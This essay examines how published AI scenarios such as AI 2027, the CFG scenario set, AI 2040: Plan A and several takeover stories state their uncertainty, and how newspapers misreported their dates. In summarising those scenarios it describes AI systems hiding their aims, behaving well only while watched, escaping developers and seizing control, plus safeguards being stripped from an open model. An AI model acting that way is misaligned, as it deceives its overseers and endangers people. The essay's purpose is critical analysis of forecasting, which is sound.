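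In the Plateau scenario, CFG assumes that developers run out of good training data, AI agents lose track during long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. In early 2027, the fictional company FrontierAI makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, using five times as much computing power as anyone has publicly used before. In the first ending, "A bright winter", the new system is only slightly better. AI shares crash, but cheap and useful tools continue to spread, and by 2029 most people treat AI as an ordinary technology. In the second, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. A rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, a research group removes its safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use it to attack businesses and local governments.

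This split depends on whether a certain training run works, which is a technical fact, so it suggests that people should prepare for both paths. In *AI 2027*, the split depends on a decision, which suggests that someone could choose the better path.

The list of assumptions helps readers decide how much of a scenario to believe. Someone who thinks companies will find enough training data can discount Plateau without discounting the other four scenarios. The list also shows that the second ending, "Decentralised mayhem", requires one of CFG's main assumptions to fail. CFG assumes at the outset that more computing power brings sharply diminishing returns and that reliable agents remain out of reach, yet this ending begins with a larger training run that produces a reliable agent.

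In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations calls the scenarios "not predictive", and the way it chose them gives no reason to assign each of the ten endings a 10% chance. The researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree on binding limits. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. They then discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest by similarity.

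Scenario writers may omit a future because it is irrelevant to their purpose rather than implausible. For example, CFG omitted futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The researchers say they did so because misuse matters more for policy and they wanted to keep the set manageable, not because such futures are unlikely. A set chosen this way will contain more trouble than a random sample of plausible futures would, so readers can't estimate the chance of a disaster by counting the endings that contain one.

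CFG notes that the UK government also used this method, called morphological analysis, for its own AI scenarios for 2030. The method shows which combinations of factors are consistent, but estimating how probable each combination is requires a separate judgement. People disagree about whether scenario writers should publish that judgement.

CFG makes one claim about probability in its summary. It calls futures without major disruption from AI unlikely, arguing that even widespread use of existing systems would change work and culture. This is a forecast, although it has no number and CFG says it isn't meant to be predictive. Readers who apply that disclaimer to the whole work could overlook the forecast.

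### A plan with odds attached

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the follow-up to *AI 2027*, describes one path in detail and sketches four others. The team has given a rough probability for the path it recommends. In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the winner adopts a plan in 2029. Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, move nearly all existing chips to datacentres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as good as the best human experts. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

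In Zvi's summary of the alternatives, Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, which he likens to *AI 2027*, the leading company uses up its lead working on safety. Plan D is to race to superintelligence, and Plan S is to shut everything down. The authors have some sympathy for Plan S but think an agreement to shut everything down would be unstable. Here the American government chooses between whole strategies, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* decides only what to do about one suspicious AI.

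Plan A is a recommendation, though Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it "plausible enough to aim for". It also makes a claim about the world without the plan, which is that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes it as a wish list in which America is assumed to be wise, while every other country has to behave believably and will cheat if it has a reason to. By his account, America's offer to China doesn't indicate how likely such an offer is, but China's acceptance reflects what Kokotajlo and colleagues think China would do.

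Readers have trouble telling which events in the plan are goals and which are there for realism. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique and improve the plan before publication, complained about this and called the plan an optimistic forecast. According to Zvi, many other readers had the same difficulty. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement, separate from the story, that sorts the events into the two kinds.

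The title uses 2040 because superintelligence arrives then in the story. People hand some powers of government to AIs that year, and the AIs soon begin improving themselves rapidly. Alexander explains that the self-improvement follows so soon only "for narrative flow". If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that it was safe, he says, people should give them until 2100. A reader who treats 2040 as a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive under such a treaty is therefore relying on timing that Alexander attributes to the needs of the story.

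The published odds are more informative than anything in either ending of *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give Plan A, "or something like it", a 5–20% chance of happening. This is the chance that governments adopt this kind of plan, not the chance that it would work. The exact story must be far less likely, since the figure covers anything similar. Whether the range reflects disagreement among the authors or uncertainty they all share is unclear from the summary.

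According to the summary, Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combining this with the 5–20% chance that the world adopts something like Plan A gives a probability between about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.2 × 0.85) that it does so and avoids total catastrophe, assuming the 15% also applies to similar plans. This range does not measure the total chance of survival, since people might also survive under another plan, or because the danger was smaller than the authors believe. The 80–95% chance that the world adopts no such plan covers the four alternatives and everything nobody thought of. A reader would need separate odds for those to know what the authors expect.

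Such odds can also go out of date quickly. Lawfare introduced its podcast interview with Kokotajlo by saying he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. A probability is of limited use without a date, because authors can change their minds while their story stays the same for years.

Ryan Greenblatt, whom the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists among the six authors, says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen". That would be a damaging admission for a forecast, but Plan A is a recommendation, so it matters more whether trying it would improve the odds enough to be worthwhile. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right, but he later decided that this showed how hard the problem was. His later view is fair only if partial success would still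 help, because a plan that fails when any one step fails is a bad plan, however hard the problem is. Greenblatt argues that Plan A is reasonably robust and that even a poorly executed version would leave the world with better inspection and more openness about AI research.

The three designs leave different things open:

| Scenario | What differs between the paths | What every path shares | What readers learn about likelihood |
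|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The committee's decision about Agent-4 and its consequences | Automated coding in 2027 and a misaligned AI that gets caught | The authors find the race more plausible, without a number |
| CFG's set | The speed of progress, the number of leading developers and a later turning point | Major disruption from AI | The scenarios are not predictions |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The strategy that the American government adopts in 2029 | Rapid progress and growing alarm in the late 2020s | 5–20% for Plan A or something like it |

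### Experiments with several scenarios

Explaining how a single outcome could come about tends to make it seem more likely. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked some participants to explain one hypothetical outcome of an event, and others to explain two. Those who explained two showed less of this bias, as long as the second outcome was plausible. It didn't have to be the opposite of the first, because participants went on to consider other possibilities that nobody had asked them about.

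In experiments that Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), working with several scenarios generally led people to give wider ranges for quantities they were unsure of. He argued that a detailed story makes an unexpected future seem likelier than it should, and that this error counteracts people's overconfidence in the future they already expected.

People can give a wider range without feeling less certain. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek measured range and confidence separately in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) and found that scenarios affected them differently. A survey that asked readers of *AI 2027* only how confident they felt could therefore miss a change in their estimates.

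These results give some reason to think that a second ending helps, but two endings that share one path probably won't have the same effect as two separate scenarios. The race and slowdown endings differ on whether humans stay in control, but not on when AI will automate coding or whether it will be misaligned. If detail makes events seem more likely, as Schoemaker supposed, it will make the events in the shared chapters seem more likely, and neither ending will offset that. A reader could become more confident that AI will take over AI research in 2027 while becoming less confident that it will kill everyone.

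Even for the outcome, the effect may be weaker than in the experiments. Hirt and Markman's participants had to work out both explanations, whereas a visitor to the website can read only one ending. And if the alternative must be plausible, the slowdown ending will have little effect on a reader who agrees with Harms about the miracles. CFG's set is closer to what the psychologists tested, because Plateau offers a different account of the technology itself. The tabletop exercises are also closer, because players have to construct a future instead of reading one. But they too begin with a superhuman coder already built, so nothing prompts players to imagine a world in which it arrives late.

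## What do other published scenarios say about their own reliability?

Writers have presented other AI scenarios as realistic histories, worst cases, answers to "what if" questions and plain fiction. Six texts published between 2021 and 2026 cover most of this range.

*What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's forerunner of *AI 2027*, goes year by year from 2022 to 2026 and stops before AI becomes dangerous. In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an experimental AI escapes from its developer overnight and destroys humanity within about a month. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a company's AI that hides its aims and then seizes control. In Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025), AIs mostly do what people ask, but competition leaves people with less and less influence over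 the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put a takeover story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on its blog in January 2026.

| Text | Label | Where the label is | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
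| Kokotajlo | As realistic as the author can make it | Introduction | How probable such a detailed story is |
| Branwen | Fictional short story | Description above the text | Whether a similar takeover is likely |
| Clymer | A plausible worst case and not a prediction | Introduction | How unlikely the story is |
| Laine | How the future might go if current trends in AI continue | Introduction | Whether the trends will continue |
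| Yudkowsky and Soares | One extinction scenario | Heading of the story's part of the book | The route and the date |
| Veld | What happens when superhuman AIs compete | Title | How likely such a competition is |

None of these labels includes a probability. Readers have to look at the introductions, the stories and sometimes the comments underneath to find out what the authors doubt.

### The most realistic story its author knew

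Kokotajlo says in his introduction that his story is as realistic as he can currently make it, meaning that he knows of no similarly detailed story that is clearly more plausible. Like the "best guess" in *AI 2027*, this compares his story with other stories and doesn't imply that it is probable.

For "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on, so mistakes in one year carry over into the next. He admits that at "numerous points" he wrote something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better, and he fully expects the world to diverge from the story quickly. But the introduction doesn't identify the implausible points, so readers can't discount them separately.

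Some doubts in the story itself concern more specific claims, which a reader can check one by one. Kokotajlo wrote that most Americans get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, then added a note that a reader, Katja Grace, had said this was probably an exaggeration. He still expected such sites to become more dominant by 2024, but didn't know whether their share would exceed 50%. In another note, he said he took his estimates of falling training costs from a colleague's forecast. Compared with her, he expected costs to fall about 50% faster in the near term and companies to be somewhat less willing to spend.

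The title originally included a label too. A copy dated 7 August 2021 is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. A "median future" has no exact meaning, because whole histories, unlike dates, don't come in an order that would give them a median. Most readers would probably take it to mean a guess in which events move neither especially fast nor especially slowly.

In a review comment after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo wrote that in 2021 his median for AI had been "something like 2029", but he didn't say which event this referred to. His story was faster than that. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over that year, and he imagined that a singularity, meaning runaway technological change, would follow between 2027 and 2029. He ended the published story at 2026 because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and wanted to publish the rest.

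In the same comment, Kokotajlo said that many readers who thought transformative AI was more than 20 years away had found the story about right. He believed they had missed how close its AIs were to automating AI research and taking over. If so, omitting the ending hid the most disputed part of his view. One reader who learned of the ending replied that he expected AGI in the mid-2030s and its dramatic effects in the 2050s or 2060s. The published years alone would not have shown him how much he and Kokotajlo disagreed.

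### Fiction with references

Branwen calls his text a fictional short story and sets it in "20XX", so nobody can check its dates against real events. He says in the preface that the story is meant to stretch the reader's imagination and make the machine learning of 2022 look unfamiliar. He doesn't estimate how likely such events are. The only probabilities in the plot are the AI's own estimates, and it at first gives a 0.001% chance that it is the villain of an old story about a dangerous AI.

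The narrator of Branwen's story admits that the plot depends on luck. Most runs of the experiment fail, and a model this small would normally have little chance of the breakthrough that makes it dangerous. Branwen offers six possible explanations for its success, from one well-chosen line of code to a hardware fault, and doesn't choose between them. This is a useful way to mark a weak step, because a reader who rejects one explanation still has five to consider. The narrator also says that the AI could have hidden for years or even decades, and calls its decision to hurry the biggest mistake it ever made.

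A caveat in fiction may also be a joke. Late in Branwen's story, the narrator insists for a paragraph that the AI doesn't really think, plan or learn, and then adds that the deaths are real. Branwen is making fun of people who find such distinctions reassuring, so the passage isn't evidence that Branwen doubts the scenario.

The fiction label applies to the story's events, but the text also implies a factual claim, that events like these could happen without anyone discovering a new kind of AI. In the preface, Branwen proposes imagining a sudden takeover using only known kinds of neural networks and known effects of making them larger. He describes the story as grounded in research and provides an annotated version with links to papers, which readers have to switch on or scroll down to find. The implied claim could be false, and the fiction label wouldn't excuse that error.

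Critics have debated Branwen's story as a set of claims about how real AI abilities develop. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objects that if a general model could find new ways to break into computers, thousands of specialised models would have found them long before. Another replies that this is an open question and gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that outperformed many systems built for single language tasks.

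### Stories that begin with "if"

Laine introduces his scenario as one way the future might go if current trends in AI continue. He calls it "deliberately extremely specific" and prefers concrete guesses to general descriptions of trends. Readers who agree that current trends will continue can still expect very different futures, so the condition is a less exact guide to when to stop believing the scenario than it seems.

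One commenter thought that AI progress in the story mysteriously slowed around 2030. Laine replied that it didn't. In the world he imagined, AIs do research at unprecedented speed after about 2028, but they still need expensive experiments, and a lack of intelligence now holds back few things, so people hardly notice further gains. The commenter expected robot-run factories to multiply much faster than in the story, but stressed that he wasn't confident.

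The assumed growth rate makes a large difference over a few decades. In the scenario, robot factories on Mars are on course to cover the planet by 2055. Another comment checks this with a calculation that starts from one square mile of factories and a surface of 55 million square miles, which takes about 26 doublings to cover. That would take 26 years at one doubling a year, which is roughly how fast a car factory can produce its own weight in cars, according to the comment. It would take six months at one doubling a week, which the comment describes as closer to what advanced technology could achieve. Current trends in AI don't show which rate is right, because no one has built such factories.

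Laine acknowledged several weak points when he replied to readers in the comments. When one reader called a breakthrough in physics unrealistic, he admitted that he was not an expert and explained his intuition. He also expressed a serious doubt about the long-run outcome. He was not sure how the story should continue after 2040, and he saw plausible arguments both for endless, ruthless competition and for a permanent order that nobody could change.

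Readers also questioned a step on which the AIs' good behaviour depends. By 2027 in the story, researchers know how to train a model to let people change its goals. One reader asked whether Laine was just declaring the problem solved. Another thought the step somewhat plausible and very important if true, but worried that models might recognise the tests and behave well only while people were watching. Someone who shares this worry could accept everything Laine says about products, companies and jobs and still expect a takeover.

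Veld's title, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, contains a condition too, which is that several such AIs exist and compete. As with the endings of *AI 2027*, the probability of the whole scenario also depends on how likely that condition is, and the word "when" could lead a reader to overlook this.

Where Veld's scenario was published may affect how readers interpret it. The AI Futures Project lists it in its blog index between an update to the project's forecasting model and an invitation to forecast AI progress in 2026. Most posts in the index have a one-line description. For example, *AI 2040: Plan A* is described as "The least bad plan we currently know of", so visitors can see that it is a recommendation. Veld's scenario has only three dots in place of a description, so someone browsing the index can't tell whether it is another forecast.

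### What "not a prediction" can mean

Clymer says in his introduction that his story is not a prediction, by which he means that he considers its events improbable. He doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or to be so hard to control. He calls the story his worst nightmare and says he drew it from the most devastating futures that he still finds plausible.

This caveat is informative because it gives the direction of the error. If Clymer is right about his own story, the real world will probably be slower and safer. But he could mean a 20% chance of something this bad or a 2% chance, and these might call for different precautions. If two years passed without a takeover, that would not show that he had misjudged the danger, since he didn't expect one so soon. To refute him, a critic would have to show that such futures are too unlikely to be called "plausible".

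An author can also use the phrase to avoid giving a probability. CFG calls its set of scenarios "not predictive" in this sense. It never said that it expects none of them to happen, and one could be very close to what does happen. Branwen's fiction label also gives no probability, although most people would assume that a plot with so much luck in it is unlikely.

Sometimes an author doesn't want readers to treat a wrong guess as a sign of bad judgement. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the world to diverge from his story, and he challenged anyone who would later hold this against him to show a story they had written themselves in 2021. He said he would "bow deeply in respect" if theirs was as detailed as his and more accurate.

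The challenge is partly fair. Every detailed story contains mistakes that are easy to spot five years later, and comparing forecasters who took similar risks is better than comparing one of them with perfect foresight. But a critic who made a single claim in 2021, such as that AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy before 2025, could have been right where Kokotajlo was wrong without writing a five-year history. A critic who thought the evidence couldn't support such a history would have had nothing to show him. Comparing forecasts claim by claim would be fairer.

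An author who asks for this kind of leniency should also be careful about taking credit. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander jokes that would-be prophets describe broad kinds of outcome and then ask forgiveness for the surprises. Kokotajlo was more specific, and he later treated the 2021 text as a set of forecasts. In the foreword to *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, he says he had intended to "keep writing predictions" until AGI and beyond. Anyone who credits him with the successes listed in the foreword must also count the failures against him. He seems to accept this, since he evaluated the text himself for the magazine Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

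Because these disclaimers mean different things, a reader should lower the probability of Clymer's story, look elsewhere for the probability of CFG's, and compare Kokotajlo's with what others forecast at the time. A disclaimer is clearest when the author also says what they do expect. Clymer does this in general terms, saying he expects slower progress and more manageable AI.

### A confident ending and a confident path

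In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. They distinguish this easy prediction from hard ones, such as the exact route and date, which they claim to know little about. The story about an AI named Sable in the middle of the book is an illustration, and their prediction that everyone will die doesn't depend on its events.

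In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the team is more confident in its account of 2025 and 2026 than in the ending. This difference is easy to miss because the AI Futures Project, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), calls all of *AI 2027* "a descriptive forecast" to distinguish it from the recommendations the group planned to publish next.

Either position can be reasonable. A weather forecaster can predict tomorrow's weather in London better than the weather there in three weeks, because small errors grow. But the forecaster can also be certain that January will be colder than July without knowing the temperature on any particular day, because the tilt of the Earth affects every day.

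The AI Futures Project compares a superior AI to a much better chess player, which is a good reason to doubt its account of the takeover. But someone who can't predict a grandmaster's moves against a beginner can still predict who will win, and Yudkowsky and Soares need the contest between humanity and superintelligence to be like that game. Thousands of past chess games show that the stronger player wins, but nobody has seen a contest with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that there would be a contest at all, since a powerful AI that wanted people to flourish would have no reason to fight humanity.

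Authors who present a confident path need evidence about its particular steps and dates. They can measure how fast computing power and test scores have grown, ask whether the trend has held long enough to extend it, and check whether their earlier forecasts came true. The evidence soon improves, because readers can compare each month's events with the scenario. If an author predicts that AI will do a certain job by the end of 2026, readers can check the prediction then.

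Predicting an ending confidently requires evidence about many routes to it, including routes that nobody has described. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI through training rather than design it, and so can't choose what it will end up wanting. If this is true, it applies to Sable, to Agent-4 and to systems from companies that don't yet exist. Experiments on current AI can test parts of the argument, such as whether training instils the goals that developers intended. But the whole claim remains untested until someone builds superintelligence, and by then a test would come too late to be useful. If nobody ever builds it, that won't refute the claim, which is only about what happens if someone does.

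An objection that applies to every route to superintelligence can lower an estimate of extinction risk far more than one that refutes the author's particular story, even if the critic never mentions that story. Suppose superintelligence could arrive by 50 equally likely routes, and an author thinks each has a 95% chance of ending in extinction, which makes the total chance 95%. If a critic proves that the route in the author's story can't end that way, the total falls to 49/50 × 95%, or about 93%. If another critic instead shows that on every route people have an even chance of noticing a dangerous AI and correcting it in time, the total falls by half, to 47.5%.

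*AI 2027* raises an objection of the second kind when it notes that Agent-4 might care about people to some extent. If ordinary training often produced such concern, some takeovers would leave people alive, however the AI took control. To answer this objection, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that such concern is very rare or wouldn't be enough to save anyone, since changing the details of Sable's story wouldn't address it.

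Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, expects the default course to end in takeover and extinction, but Rodriguez reports that he gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of achieving a future with international agreements, hardware that allows inspectors to enforce them, and democratic decisions about the values of superintelligent AI. This does not directly contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is about superintelligence built with something like present methods. A world with such agreements might have time to develop better methods. Comparing the two views would require Kokotajlo's odds for a world that goes ahead with present methods.

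### When "this is only a story" is a fair answer

A critic might object that a real company would have noticed a certain clue in Sable's story. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that this is only a story, and that their conclusion doesn't depend on the company missing that clue. But this answer fails if companies would notice such clues and act on them in time in nearly every case, because the conclusion would then be doubtful whatever the plot.

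The AI Futures Project can't answer critics of its account of 2025 and 2026 by calling it only a story, because that part is meant as a forecast. If AI agents turn out to be much less useful in 2026 than the scenario describes, the team will have been wrong about the part it claimed to know best. It can give that answer about the October vote and the type of contract with the Pentagon, which it said in advance was arbitrary.

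The defense that a scenario is "only a story" also becomes less convincing with repetition. Suppose critics find a fault in Sable's story, its writers replace it, and critics find a similar fault in each of the next ten versions. Although each version was only an example, together the failures suggest that takeover is harder than the writers believed. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project applies a test like this to other people's policies, asking whether anyone can write a plausible story in which a given proposal makes the world better. It thinks many proposals fail. By the same standard, one plausible takeover story is modest evidence that takeover is possible, and repeated failure to write one would be evidence against it.

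Reading about Sable may give someone who can't imagine how an AI could take over good reason to reconsider. To judge how likely a takeover is, readers have to turn to the chapters of argument before and after the story.

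## Did the caveats reach the press and the public?

People who read about a scenario in a newspaper see only the caveats that the journalist passes on. *AI 2027* is a good case study because many outlets covered it and the authors later published what they had believed at each stage. Its readers included US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios.

Several newspapers told readers that 2027 was only the authors' most likely year. But after the authors published new forecasts in December 2025, the same newspapers compared 2027 with a different kind of figure, so they reported a much longer delay than the authors' changes of mind supported.

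### Why the story takes place in 2027

Kokotajlo led the project, and the story follows his view of the timing. When drafting began in January 2024, his median for AGI (the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving) was 2027. Lifland recalls the reasoning in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). AI already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train it to do those.

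Lifland, who wrote most of the first draft, had a median of 2038 at the time. The two men's medians then moved closer together, as the dates in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* show:

| Median for AGI | January 2024, when drafting began | April 2025, at publication | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 |
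| Lifland | 2038 | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between good benchmark scores and real work. The team considered setting the story a year later, but Kokotajlo says the change wasn't worth the rewriting because it wouldn't have affected the story's implications much. He says the team would have rewritten the story if the new research had made 2027 look implausible. The other authors were content with 2027 because they all considered it one of the most likely years, or close to it.

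Scott Alexander was open about this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and explained that the team had kept 2027 partly because it would be "annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly one chance in five of things moving at least that fast. The foreword to *AI 2027* has no caveat as easy to use, and visitors who went straight to the website had only the phrase "somewhat longer" in the first note.

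### Is the most likely year a fair choice?

Some readers thought the team should have chosen a later date. One argued that authors with medians of 2028 and 2031 would naturally set their story in 2029 or 2030, and that picking the most likely year instead seemed slightly dishonest. This reader also worried that if 2027 passed without AGI, many people would conclude that the authors are always wrong and ignore the rest of their argument.

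Kokotajlo says in his defence that 2027 was still his single most likely year and that he had disclosed his later median. He mentioned it in the first note, in several posts and in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose. He says he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of it.

One of his co-authors proposed a more general rule, that a scenario may use any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the author's forecast, as long as the author is transparent about the choice. By Alexander's description, *AI 2027* was at about the 20th percentile, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what counts as transparent. The authors told the truth about their choice in a note, but the note gave no years, even though the title did. The same co-author later conceded that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and his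 own.

Another defence compares the scenario to a work plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months but, when asked to list the steps, produce a plan that takes four. The extra two months are for delays that will probably occur but that nobody can name in advance. By this reasoning, a story in which things go as planned should end earlier than the authors expect. The comparison explains well why a step-by-step story tends to run fast. But a manager who sees only the four-month plan will promise the work too early, so the manager also needs to see the six-month estimate, in a prominent place.

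Another argument for an early date is that people should be warned about a serious danger that could come sooner than they think, even if the chance is below 50%. But a story written for that purpose should be labelled as a warning, and *AI 2027* states in its foreword that its goal is predictive accuracy. A reader who believes the foreword will take 2027 as the date the authors expect.

Using the mode was therefore defensible, but the scenario was not presented carefully enough to support that defence. The title is the part of a scenario that most people remember, and this one names a year by which even Kokotajlo thought AGI had less than a 50% chance of arriving. That year could easily pass without AGI even if his judgement was sound.

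### A delayed doomsday

In late December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model*, a mathematical model of when AI will reach milestones such as full automation of coding and superintelligence. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model did. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point.

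Newspapers reported this as a postponed apocalypse. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opens with an expert who has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Further down, it mentions that the authors had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. It then reports that they now expect AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gives 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

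The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* similarly describes 2027 as the most likely year for automated coding and gives 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. A reader of either article would probably conclude that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast by seven years.

He hadn't. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its graph. Lifland's had moved about three and a half years.

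Part of the apparent delay came from comparing a mode with a different kind of figure. In the invented distribution given earlier, the mode, or most likely year for AGI, was 2027 and the median was 2029. A journalist who took the mode from an old article and the median from a new one would report a two-year delay, even if the forecaster's probabilities had not changed.

The newspapers also attributed the new date to the wrong person. At the time, the forecasting website opened with a prediction based on the estimates of Lifland, who had expected later dates than Kokotajlo all along. The articles presented this prediction as a change in Kokotajlo's view, so part of the seven-year difference came from the existing disagreement between the two men.

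The new figure wasn't quite what Lifland believed, either. The website showed the model's result with each of its many uncertain inputs set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median of the whole forecast. Suppose a project has ten tasks, done one after another, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking four. The median for each task is one month, so adding the medians gives ten months. But about four of the tasks will probably be slow, and the median for the whole project is 22 months. Lifland also adjusts the model's results for things it leaves out. For AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, his own median was a year and a half earlier than the model's output.

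The Independent also reported "about a three-year delay", close to what the team had found when it compared its old and new models. But a three-year delay from 2027 would end in 2030, not 2034. The article gives both figures without explaining the difference, so readers couldn't tell which one described a change of mind.

Both newspapers quoted a post by Kokotajlo that should have made them doubt the 2034 date. He wrote that the team had already expected dates later than 2027 at publication, and that its timelines were now "a bit longer still", which does not fit a seven-year shift from 2027 to 2034. He then gave his current answer as around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. The Guardian left that part out, while The Independent included it but kept 2034 as well. The Independent also presented the post as an explanation of the December model, although Kokotajlo had written it in November.

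The Guardian also noted that the new forecast "does not contain a guess" for when AI may destroy humanity. This is accurate but misleading, because the remark comes after the word "delays" and so sounds like a retraction. The December publication was about what AI will be able to do and when, so it had no reason to include such a date.

### What survived the retelling

Other outlets retold the story in their own languages, and comparing their versions shows which caveats are easiest to lose. The table below covers the two British articles and three others: *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* from the Croatian news site tportal, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* from the Romanian news site HotNews.ro, and *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* from the Croatian technology magazine Bug.

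| Outlet | How it described the 2027 date | Did it report that the authors already expected later dates? | Did it limit extinction to one possible ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Examiner | A "most likely" guess | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | The most likely year | Yes | Yes |
| tportal | The most likely estimate, not the only one | Yes | Yes |
| HotNews.ro | One possibility among several | No | Yes |
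| Bug | The year by which superintelligence would appear | No | No, though it spoke of the "darkest predictions" |

All five outlets gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, so a caveat about the old date didn't stop a journalist from comparing the two dates in a misleading way. To avoid this, the journalist needed to know the authors' old medians.

The press conveyed the two endings better than any caveat about dates. Lifland says in AXRP that the team included a second ending partly because it feared that a single one would make it look more confident than it was. The second ending seems to have conveyed that the outcome was uncertain, since four of the five outlets mention that extinction is only one possibility. A reporter can fit "one possible ending" into a sentence but needs a paragraph to explain the difference between a mode and a median.

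Much of the distortion came from small cuts. HotNews.ro translated the first sentence of Kokotajlo's post, which said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, but dropped the next one, which said that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. Without that second sentence, the post reads like an admission that he had expected AGI in 2027. The Romanian version also dropped a hedge unrelated to forecasting. The Guardian wrote that Vance "appeared to reference" *AI 2027* in an interview, but the Romanian version said that he did refer to it.

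Headlines dropped more of the caveats than their articles did. Bug's headline, in translation, says that Kokotajlo predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 but has now changed his mind. tportal's headline also says he warned of the end of the world by 2027, though its article correctly puts the deaths in mid-2030. In a bullet-point summary of its own report, The Independent dropped the words "most likely year" and wrote that the project had predicted AI "could" develop superintelligence by 2027.

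The Independent's main headline has a different problem. It connects an expert's warning that AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds to a "doom timeline", and it leaves out the condition he attached. The expert, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, had no part in the forecast and told the newspaper that he disagreed with its timeline. He said this outcome could happen if people don't work out how to make AI safe, and he called the likelihood an open question.

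The least accurate coverage was in the American business magazine Inc., whose article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by stating that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence doesn't exist until December 2027, and nearly everyone dies in only one of the endings, in mid-2030. A careless reading of the caveats can't explain this mistake, because the plot alone shows that the date is wrong.

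### The correction and the repairs

On 22 November 2025, more than a month before the new model appeared, the AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the project said that it didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was its most likely year, and that its medians were later. This explanation was therefore already in the website's main text when the newspapers made their comparison. But the note didn't give the medians, so a journalist who read it would have learned that 2027 was the wrong number to use, but not what the right one was.

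In its January 2026 correction, the AI Futures Project names articles in the Guardian, The Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and also directs some of its criticisms at the Washington Post. The Mirror's headline promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The project accuses the Guardian, Inc. and the Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. It says all the outlets except Inc. compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with the new model's output and treated Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

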